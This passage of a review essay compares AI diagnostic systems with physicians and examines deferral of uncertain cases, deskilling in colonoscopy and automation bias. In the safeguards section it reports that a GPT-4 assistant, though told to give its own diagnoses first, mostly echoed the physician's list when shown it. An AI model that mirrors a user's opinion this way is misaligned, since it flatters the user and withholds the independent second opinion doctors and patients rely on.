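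Three of the experiments compared o1-preview with GPT-4 and with physicians on invented or adapted cases.

| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cases about what to do next (median score) | 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| Six diagnostic cases (median score) | 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
| Twenty teaching cases (answers with full marks for explaining the reasoning) | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 for attending physicians, 16 of 72 for residents |

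The physicians in the first two rows had taken part in the earlier trials of GPT-4, so they never competed directly with o1-preview. With only six diagnostic cases, the model's lead over them could just about be due to chance. Chance cannot explain its lead on the management cases, but the size of that lead is open to dispute. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the paper, argues that this 55-point gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. One possible reason is that a marking scheme gives points for each correct item, so a model that writes at length about everything worth considering may collect more points than a doctor who writes down only what she would do.

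A fourth experiment used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model o1-preview included the right diagnosis among its suggestions for 78.3% of them and listed it first for 52%. It might have read the published answers during training. It did slightly worse on the 34 puzzles published after its training data ended (73.5%) than on the older ones (79.8%), but the difference could easily be chance. Memory therefore seems to explain little of the result.

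Two findings from Brodeur and colleagues fit badly with the idea that reasoning at length helps a machine most on the tasks where doctors most need to deliberate. They asked o1-preview to estimate how likely a disease was before and after a test, a task 553 clinicians had also done. Overall, o1-preview was only modestly better than GPT-4, though both models' estimates varied much less than the clinicians' did. The model also did not include significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but GPT-4 and the physicians were already fairly good at including these.

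The last experiment used the real records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The full o1 model and two attending physicians suggested diagnoses from each record as it stood at three moments. Two other physicians scored the suggestions without knowing who had made them, and could almost never tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the suggestions included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

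| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage, when the patient arrived | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician had seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest at triage, where there is least information and a clinician has to rely on a quick impression. Someone who favours leaving first impressions to clinicians would expect roughly the reverse. The lead was modest in numbers of patients, with the model correct on about nine more at triage than the better of the two physicians. It also concerns only diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objects to the press release's phrase "emergency room decisions"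 because the model was giving a second opinion on the diagnosis, not managing patients. Brodeur and colleagues say much the same. Emergency staff mostly have to decide who can wait, who needs admission and what to do immediately, and they can often do so without a diagnosis.

The experiment was also limited to text, so the model had information about a patient's colour or breathing only if someone had typed it in. The two physicians worked from the same text, so the comparison was fair, but it didn't test the model against doctors who could see their patients.

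### A panel of simulated doctors

In most of these tests, someone else had already chosen the questions and ordered the investigations. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in October 2026, does both itself. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history, then which tests to order, and revises its list of possible diagnoses after each result, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

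*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report from 字母榜, describes a single language model that plays five members of a panel. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. Another chooses up to three tests in each round, preferring those that would help distinguish between these diseases. A third argues against the diagnosis the others favour and points to findings that don't fit it. The other two monitor cost and check the work.

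The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 published puzzle cases. In *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports that physicians managed 22% without reference material and 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet. These aids, which physicians lacked in Microsoft's earlier comparison, narrow the gap but leave most of it. On records of emergency patients, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) describes these as common emergency presentations, so the system's advantage isn't limited to unusual cases.

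One case shows what the panel adds. A patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and concluded that several causes were combined. The orchestrator linked the gum and tooth problems to an old gastric bypass and a diet with hardly any fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, and the patient had scurvy.

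It is hard to say whether this case needed recognition or deliberation. Bleeding gums in someone who eats no fruit is a textbook illness script, and a doctor who had treated scurvy might have recognised it immediately, but most doctors have never seen a patient with scurvy and would have to work it out. 字母榜 reports that when the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck to their first idea when working alone, even though these models reason at length before answering. In doctors this is called anchoring, and advocates of the slow check blame it on intuition.

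IT之家 reports that, by the study's own data, much of the improvement in scores came from better underlying models, and the panel added to it. It also reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best among models from several companies.

The cases also left out much of medicine. An editor had picked each one because it was instructive, and each had a known answer. The tired woman of forty-five may have no disease that explains her tiredness, and a system that does well when there is always something to find could order many tests for her. Microsoft estimated that its system spent a half to a third as much as the physicians did, but all the patients in that comparison turned out to have a disease. The physicians were generalists, whereas in a hospital a specialist or a team would usually take over such patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026)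 points out that the simulation also did not measure whether anyone got better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose emergency records Brodeur and colleagues used.

Still, these results weaken the premise that machines will do badly on rare diseases because they lack labelled examples. The premise holds for a program that learns from pictures, but a language model learns from text, and doctors have written about some rare diseases, such as scurvy, for centuries. Existing writing would not help with a disease that nobody has described yet, and none of these experiments includes one.

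Machines are weaker at some stages of deliberation. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, in which current models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities beforehand. This is compatible with o1's lead over doctors at triage, because the model's own accuracy was also lowest there, but the physicians' fell further.

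It is also unclear how much the written reasoning contributes. o1-preview came later than GPT-4 and probably improved on it in other ways, so the large gain on management cases can't be attributed to reasoning alone. In another comparison, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two reasoning models each diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly. Most of the reasoning models did slightly better than the general ones, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

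### Models that answer in one pass

Comparing models of the same family with and without reasoning is a fairer way to find out what reasoning adds. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, as part of a test of four "System 1 models". Such a model receives text, up to four images, or both, and a question with a fixed set of answers. It returns a probability for every answer in one pass through the network and writes nothing. An ordinary language model produces its answer piece by piece and can build on what it has already written, so the text acts a little like working memory.

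Yang and colleagues tested the four models on 86 tasks (179,111 cases) that they had not trained the models to do. Before looking at the results, they sorted the tasks by where the answer could be found. The table averages the AUROC of the best model for each task, so it slightly overstates the performance of any single model a hospital might buy.

| Where the answer lies | AUROC | Examples |
|---|---|---|
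| In general medical knowledge | 0.94 | Licensing-exam questions, 0.99 |
| Stated in a text | 0.93 | Findings named in a chest X-ray report, 1.00 |
| In several findings that must be weighed together | 0.83 | Urgency at triage; whether a genetic variant is harmful |
| In the general character of an image | 0.89 | Body part, type of scan, picture quality |
| In an abnormality on a flat image | 0.84 | Signs of disease on an X-ray |
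| In an abnormality somewhere in a CT or MRI scan | 0.69 | Bleeding inside the skull, 0.90; clot in the lung, 0.54 |

The name "System 1 model" describes how the machine processes a question, not how a clinician would. In under half a second, the model correctly answers a licensing question that a medical student works through slowly, ruling out one answer after another. But it does barely better than chance at finding a clot on a lung scan, where a radiologist relies largely on trained perception. A hospital that bought a System 1 model to take over its doctors' System 1 work, as the rule of automating recognition might seem to recommend, would be using it for some of the tasks it does worst.

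The poor results on scans reflect the limits of these models more than those of machines in general. A model could accept only four images at a time, so the researchers used single slices, three to ten millimetres apart, and a small clot can lie between two slices. They also had to shrink mammograms until the tiny flecks of calcium that can indicate cancer covered only a few pixels. Programs trained for a particular kind of image did far better. On tasks with a comparable published result, the best System 1 model typically scored 0.17 below that result for imaging but only 0.01 below it for text. Radiologists had an AUROC of 0.86 for finding prostate cancer on MRI scans, while the best System 1 model had only 0.59. The text scores may be too high, because the test questions are public and some may have been in the models' training data.

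The most informative judgement task was triage, in which nurses gave emergency patients the right level of urgency 85% of the time and the best model 56%. Some of this gap may come from things a nurse sees that a written summary omits, although Yang and colleagues think the models had all the relevant information. They attribute the gap to the lack of an intermediate step in which a model could weigh one finding against another. The results for genetic variants suggest another weakness. The best model classified 73% of the variants correctly, against 95% for a points system that anyone can apply by hand. Adding up those points, like checking repeat prescriptions, is deliberation that ordinary software can do.

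Comparing models within the same family supports the explanation about weighing findings. Over 32 tasks, the language models that reasoned in writing were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than their System 1 versions and took 11 to 76 times as long. With the reasoning switched off, the two open-weight models that Yang and colleagues compared were no more accurate than their System 1 versions. On the five tasks that called for clinical judgement, reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points for one of these models and 15 for the other. So the models do show something like the human distinction, because slow processing helps most when several findings have to be combined. But the sample was only 100 cases per task, and a gain of 15 points would still have left the best model well behind the triage nurses. Larger models, which the study didn't test, would probably do better.

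The tasks that machines do well are not the same as the tasks that doctors do by recognition. When the relevant facts are already in words, a good language model can often match or beat a generalist on work that takes the generalist time and effort. When the facts are in a picture, the result depends mainly on whether developers have trained a program on pictures of that kind. Diabetic eye screening is a good candidate for automation because developers have trained programs on retinal photographs. In 2016, when supervised learning from labelled examples was most of what AI could do, an expert's ability to grade a photograph quickly was a useful clue that the task could be automated, but it is now a poor one.

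### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

A hospital could instead let the program handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a clinician, whatever kind of thinking each case requires. For this to work, the program has to attach a well-calibrated probability to each answer. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

Yang and colleagues tested this by withholding the half of each model's answers in which it had least confidence. On text tasks, accuracy rose from 76–83% on all answers to 96–99% on the confident half. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 pathology reports right, including 485 of the 500 about which it is most confident, it gets only 315 of the other 500 right, or 63%. If a clinician reads those 500 instead and gets 90% right, she and the model together get 935 right, and she reads only half the reports. This improves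 on the model alone as long as she is more accurate than the model on the reports she reads, even if she is not more accurate overall.

On images, the same method worked less well. Withholding half the answers raised accuracy from 66–70% to 79–91%, so at least 9% of the confident answers were still wrong. OpenAI's model in the study, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, was overconfident, and only about 80% of its most confident answers on images were right. The models' confidence was least reliable on the tasks they did worst. A hospital therefore has to test whether a program is good at a task before relying on deferral, and check the program's calibration on its own patients. One model's accuracy on identical exam questions fell from 93% in English to 54% in Yoruba, so a confidence threshold chosen using English records could be badly wrong for patients whose notes are in another language.

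MASAI is the best evidence that sorting patients by a program's output can work in practice, although its score measured cancer risk rather than the program's uncertainty. Every mammogram needed the same kind of thinking, so a rule based on type of thinking would have treated them all alike. The program's scores separated mammograms that needed a second reader from those that didn't, and interval cancers did not become more common. The AI in Zeltzer's urgent care study likewise gave no advice when its confidence was low. Neither study compared deferral with a rule based on type of thinking, so the evidence for the comparison is indirect. Even without a trial, deferral has a practical advantage because a hospital can measure a program's confidence and check it against results, while nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a doctor is recognising or deliberating.

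Deferral does not help with choices that depend on a patient's values, however confident the program is. It also misses unusual patients who look typical, like the young woman with herpes simplex. A hospital can discover these errors only if clinicians also read a random sample of the cases the program was confident about, which uses up some of the time the program saved.

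## What automating routine recognition does to clinicians' skill and vigilance

A clinician who handles a program's low-confidence cases, or rereads a sample of its high-confidence ones, has to be good at the work. People planning how to divide tasks between doctors and machines usually assume she is, but the division also changes what she practises on and how closely she has to look. She might lose an ability because a machine now does the task (deskilling), or keep the ability but stop using it because she accepts the machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

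### Learning from ordinary cases

The argument from training is that clinicians build their illness scripts largely from typical patients and need those scripts to notice when a case is odd, as the young woman's "recurrent shingles" was. If a clinic sent every typical rash to a program, its trainees would have little to compare the odd ones with, and would be worse at the deliberation they are still expected to do when recognition is automated.

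Researchers have observed parts of this chain. Clinicians who had seen more patients with a disease named more of its enabling conditions, and residents who knew the differences between lookalike diseases gave fewer misleading diagnoses. Practice on cases with feedback also made residents harder to mislead. The rest of the chain is inferred. Trainees in a clinic that automates typical cases would plausibly do worse on unusual ones, but showing this would mean following such trainees for years. It is also unclear how many ordinary cases a person needs, though the similarity between Militello's newer and highly experienced nurses suggests that it may be fewer than doctors assume.

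The argument also depends on the assumption that trainees learn simply by seeing cases. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in precision medicine, gives a more careful version of the usual account, in which trainees lose chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. An experiment with Chinese medical students, described by the physician Azra Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, suggests that correction matters a great deal. Some students could ask an AI for answers, some had an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and some worked through hard cases alone. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of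 those who had worked alone.

This result comes from a single case, and the analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students. Still, it fits Kahneman and Klein's view that practice needs feedback to build skill. A trainee who sees a hundred rashes and never learns which diagnoses were wrong may lose little when a program takes over diagnosing them. She could learn more from a program that questioned her about the rashes than she did in the clinic.

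### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Most of the direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed detection software as part of a randomised trial. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under the new arrangement.

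The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was installed, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The detection rate fell for most of the doctors and rose for four.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the random assignment of days doesn't help rule out other explanations. It makes days with and without the software comparable after the installation. The drop was from one season to the next, and other things changed between those seasons too.

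- **The patients changed.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, and the fall remained, but their adjustment recorded only whether a patient was over sixty.
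- **The doctors may have hurried.** With so many more patients, they may have spent less time looking as they withdrew the camera. Nobody had recorded the withdrawal times.
- **The starting point may have been unusually high.** The two centres with the best detection before the installation fell furthest, one of them by 12 points from 39.7%. An unusually good autumn would produce this pattern. It would not explain why detection fell at all four centres unless the autumn had been good at most of them.

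The detection rate with the software on also suggests that the patients had changed. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, although such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points across 20 randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated the software's benefit because the unassisted doctors in them had also lost some skill. A simpler possibility is that the winter patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the drop was not due to the doctors.

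If the drop is real, the doctors probably didn't lose knowledge, since they had almost 28 years' experience on average and three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to such help become less focused and less motivated without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on. The missed growths seem to have been the less dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

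*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the main follow-up to the Polish study and shares an author with it, Yuichi Mori. It tracked 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't depend on laboratory results.

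| Share of patients with a growth found | Before the software | With the software | Without it, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (same measure) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase. So there is no clear sign that the software improved or harmed the doctors' skills. But the study could have missed a true drop of about five points in either group, nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study.

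The Polish doctors were also still switching between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and wear off once the software is gone. That would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had become less vigilant rather than less skilled. The results may also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors got no benefit from the software. Some found its sound signal disturbing, and doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it.

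Two other studies are reassuring but offer weaker evidence. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura's group in which unassisted detection held up over the three years after the software arrived, though doctors may improve over that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with the software, but they compared only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five trials with 3,158 patients, confirms that trainees find more adenomas while the software is on. It concludes that the priority for research is how trainees later perform without the software.

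None of this work directly tests the argument from training. The endoscopists remained in charge of every colonoscopy when they used the software, so they still saw as many ordinary bowels as before. A program that took typical cases away from them altogether would be a much larger change.

### When the machine is wrong

The evidence on automation bias comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides follow-up care. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms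 correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

That gap overstates the harm, because part of the 79.7% is the benefit of good advice. The gap doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded the same 12 mammograms without advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues measured unaided performance in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. Each clinician judged two cases alone and then six with predictions from a model. The researchers had systematically biased three of the six predictions.

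| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used, so a clinician might have noticed when it relied on the wrong ones. But the 2.3 points that the explanations recovered could easily be due to chance. The losses from biased predictions were also much larger than the gains from unbiased ones. On these figures, a model without explanations does more harm than good once its predictions are biased for more than about a fifth of patients.

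In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI errors still mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate a model's answers. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. Half could consult accurate suggestions from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases, while the other half had suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. Consulting the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

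The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for their reasoning, and those given accurate advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. Bihorac describes one such case, in which a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease of the link between nerve and muscle. The AI proposed the motor neurone disease ALS, and cited as support a test of the muscles' electrical activity that did not appear in the case. A physician who checked that claim against the case notes would have caught the error.

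Sánchez points out that everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course was not enough, but not how much worse they would have done without it. He also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians believed it came from a human expert. The problem may therefore be less a tendency to trust machines too much than the ordinary difficulty of judging advice when one is unsure of the answer.

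The more worrying errors for the rule of automating recognition are the abnormalities the AI fails to flag. In a study reported by Sánchez, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Apparently they took the absence of a mark as a sign that a breast was normal. A clinic that automates routine recognition produces unmarked results all day, and a doctor who sees the patient later may treat "nothing found" as settled.

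These experiments exposed doctors to far more errors than they would meet in a clinic. In the mammography experiment, three in ten suggestions after the opening set were wrong, as was half of the advice in the flawed arm of Qazi's trial. Fewer errors would harm fewer patients, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people watch a highly reliable system less closely, so doctors may miss an error that occurs once in a thousand cases.

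Attention also fades over a single day. At a Montreal hospital, endoscopists using detection software found adenomas in 49.9% of patients seen among the first three of the day and 39.9% of those seen later. Without the software, the rate stayed at about 40% throughout the day, so the software no longer helped after the third patient. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract, attributes the decline to alert fatigue.

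### Whether experience protects

Experience helps image readers resist wrong advice, though not always by much. The table combines the mammography experiment with a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*).

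| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms graded correctly when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms graded correctly when it was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Scans called unremarkable by readers working alone | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Same scans, after the AI marked a false aneurysm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

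AI did not sway the very experienced aneurysm readers, but there were few of them, and only five of the mammogram readers were in the most experienced group. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more senior residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias that the junior ones had.

The findings differ outside image reading. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their doses regardless of experience, and simple explanations added no further influence. The experiment measured how much the doses changed but not whether the changes made them worse, so it is only indirect evidence about errors. The doctors in the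 Polish study were all veterans, and The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as having expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

If experience does protect image readers, the worries about skill and vigilance are connected. Today's senior radiologists can overrule a bad suggestion partly because they read so many mammograms before software made suggestions. A hospital that tests its software with these radiologists may get good results that its next generation of readers can't repeat.

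### Whether the lost skill would matter

Some surgeons answer that medicine has lost skills before and done well. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can use the newer techniques to treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

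This is a good argument when the lost skill was only a backup and something better has replaced it. Few people mind that doctors can't count blood cells by eye as fast as a laboratory machine. The argument is less convincing for recognition. Keyhole surgeons still operate every day, so they gained a new skill in place of the old one, but a doctor whose program names the rashes may not gain any. If the argument from training is right, recognition is also more than a backup, because clinicians need it for the unusual cases they still handle. Hospitals also need skilled readers to check the programs, at least until they can do all the checking with laboratory tests or patients' later histories.

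The surgeon's argument also depends on the AI being available. At the same event Eric Poon, chief health information officer of Duke Health, observed that when it is unavailable "everybody is uncomfortable". The argument further assumes that doctors using the software do better than doctors did before it was introduced. The Polish figures, 25.3% with the software and 28.4% before it, don't show that, though differences between the patients may explain the drop.

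A more optimistic reply is that automation gives clinicians time for harder work and so makes them more skilled. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a 2026 article on how AI will augment physicians, gives documentation, billing and scheduling as examples of tasks AI could take over. Doctors lose no diagnostic practice when they hand over these tasks, so the reply is strong for clerical work. For recognition, it depends on how the saved time is used. Software cut reading work in the Swedish mammography trial by 44%, and a hospital could use the time saved for difficult cases and teaching, or for reading more mammograms. When the end of screening freed capacity in the four Polish centres, they saw more patients.

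### Safeguards

The most popular safeguard is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Health Education England's guidance for National Health Service staff, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, presents the case for it. Clinicians who see the advice first may never fully form their own opinion, whereas those who see it second notice any conflict and have to justify either changing their mind or keeping their diagnosis. But according to the guidance, clinicians can also more easily reject correct advice when they see it after making their own diagnosis.

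Two trials have tested whether doctors are more accurate when they give their opinion before seeing the AI's, and neither found that they were. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Bihorac reports average scores of 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while the AI advising them grew steadily less reliable. Some classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice. Bihorac reports that this did not improve their overall accuracy, though the safeguard ought to help when an AI is failing.

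The first trial also exposed a flaw in the method. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that the AI was instructed to list its own diagnoses before comparing them with the physician's. Yet when it received the physician's list first, its answer included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges the researchers examined, compared with 3% when it answered first. So a doctor who types in her opinion and asks for a second one may get her own back. The remedy is to withhold her answer until the AI has given its own.

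Recording a diagnosis first may still help doctors maintain their skills, since it makes them practise on every patient, but neither trial lasted long enough to test this. The extra step also uses much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

Telling doctors when to be suspicious had a better result. Qazi's group gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a score that combined the ratings of three language models from different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The test probably favours the method, because the researchers planted the errors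 in one model's advice, which gave the other models a fair chance of spotting them. Models that learned from similar text may make the same genuine mistakes, in which case the light would be green even though the advice was wrong.

To keep up skill, doctors most often propose regular practice without AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European transplant society, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice and warns of "never-skilling" in people who rely on AI before they have learned the work. The Polish study was not designed to test such practice, but it comes close. After the software was installed, the endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice, yet their detection in those colonoscopies fell. If the fall was real, regular work without the software did not prevent it.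 The Norwegian results suggest that a longer break might, or that there was little decline to prevent.

Giving the reader and the machine fully separate roles deals with automation bias most directly, because a reader who never sees the machine's answer can't defer to it. Health Education England points to breast screening, where two people already read each mammogram independently, a set procedure settles disagreements, and a program could replace one of the readers. Agarwal and colleagues' method of dividing up X-rays follows the same principle.

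Dividing cases between a program and a clinician protects the clinician's skill only if she still gets ordinary cases. A radiologist who reads only the mammograms that a program flags sees far more cancers than usual, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may change how readily she calls something abnormal, without her noticing. A hospital could mix in a random, unmarked share of the mammograms that the program has cleared, a sample it needs anyway to find the program's confident errors. Trainees could read these mammograms first, then see the program's answer and any final diagnosis.
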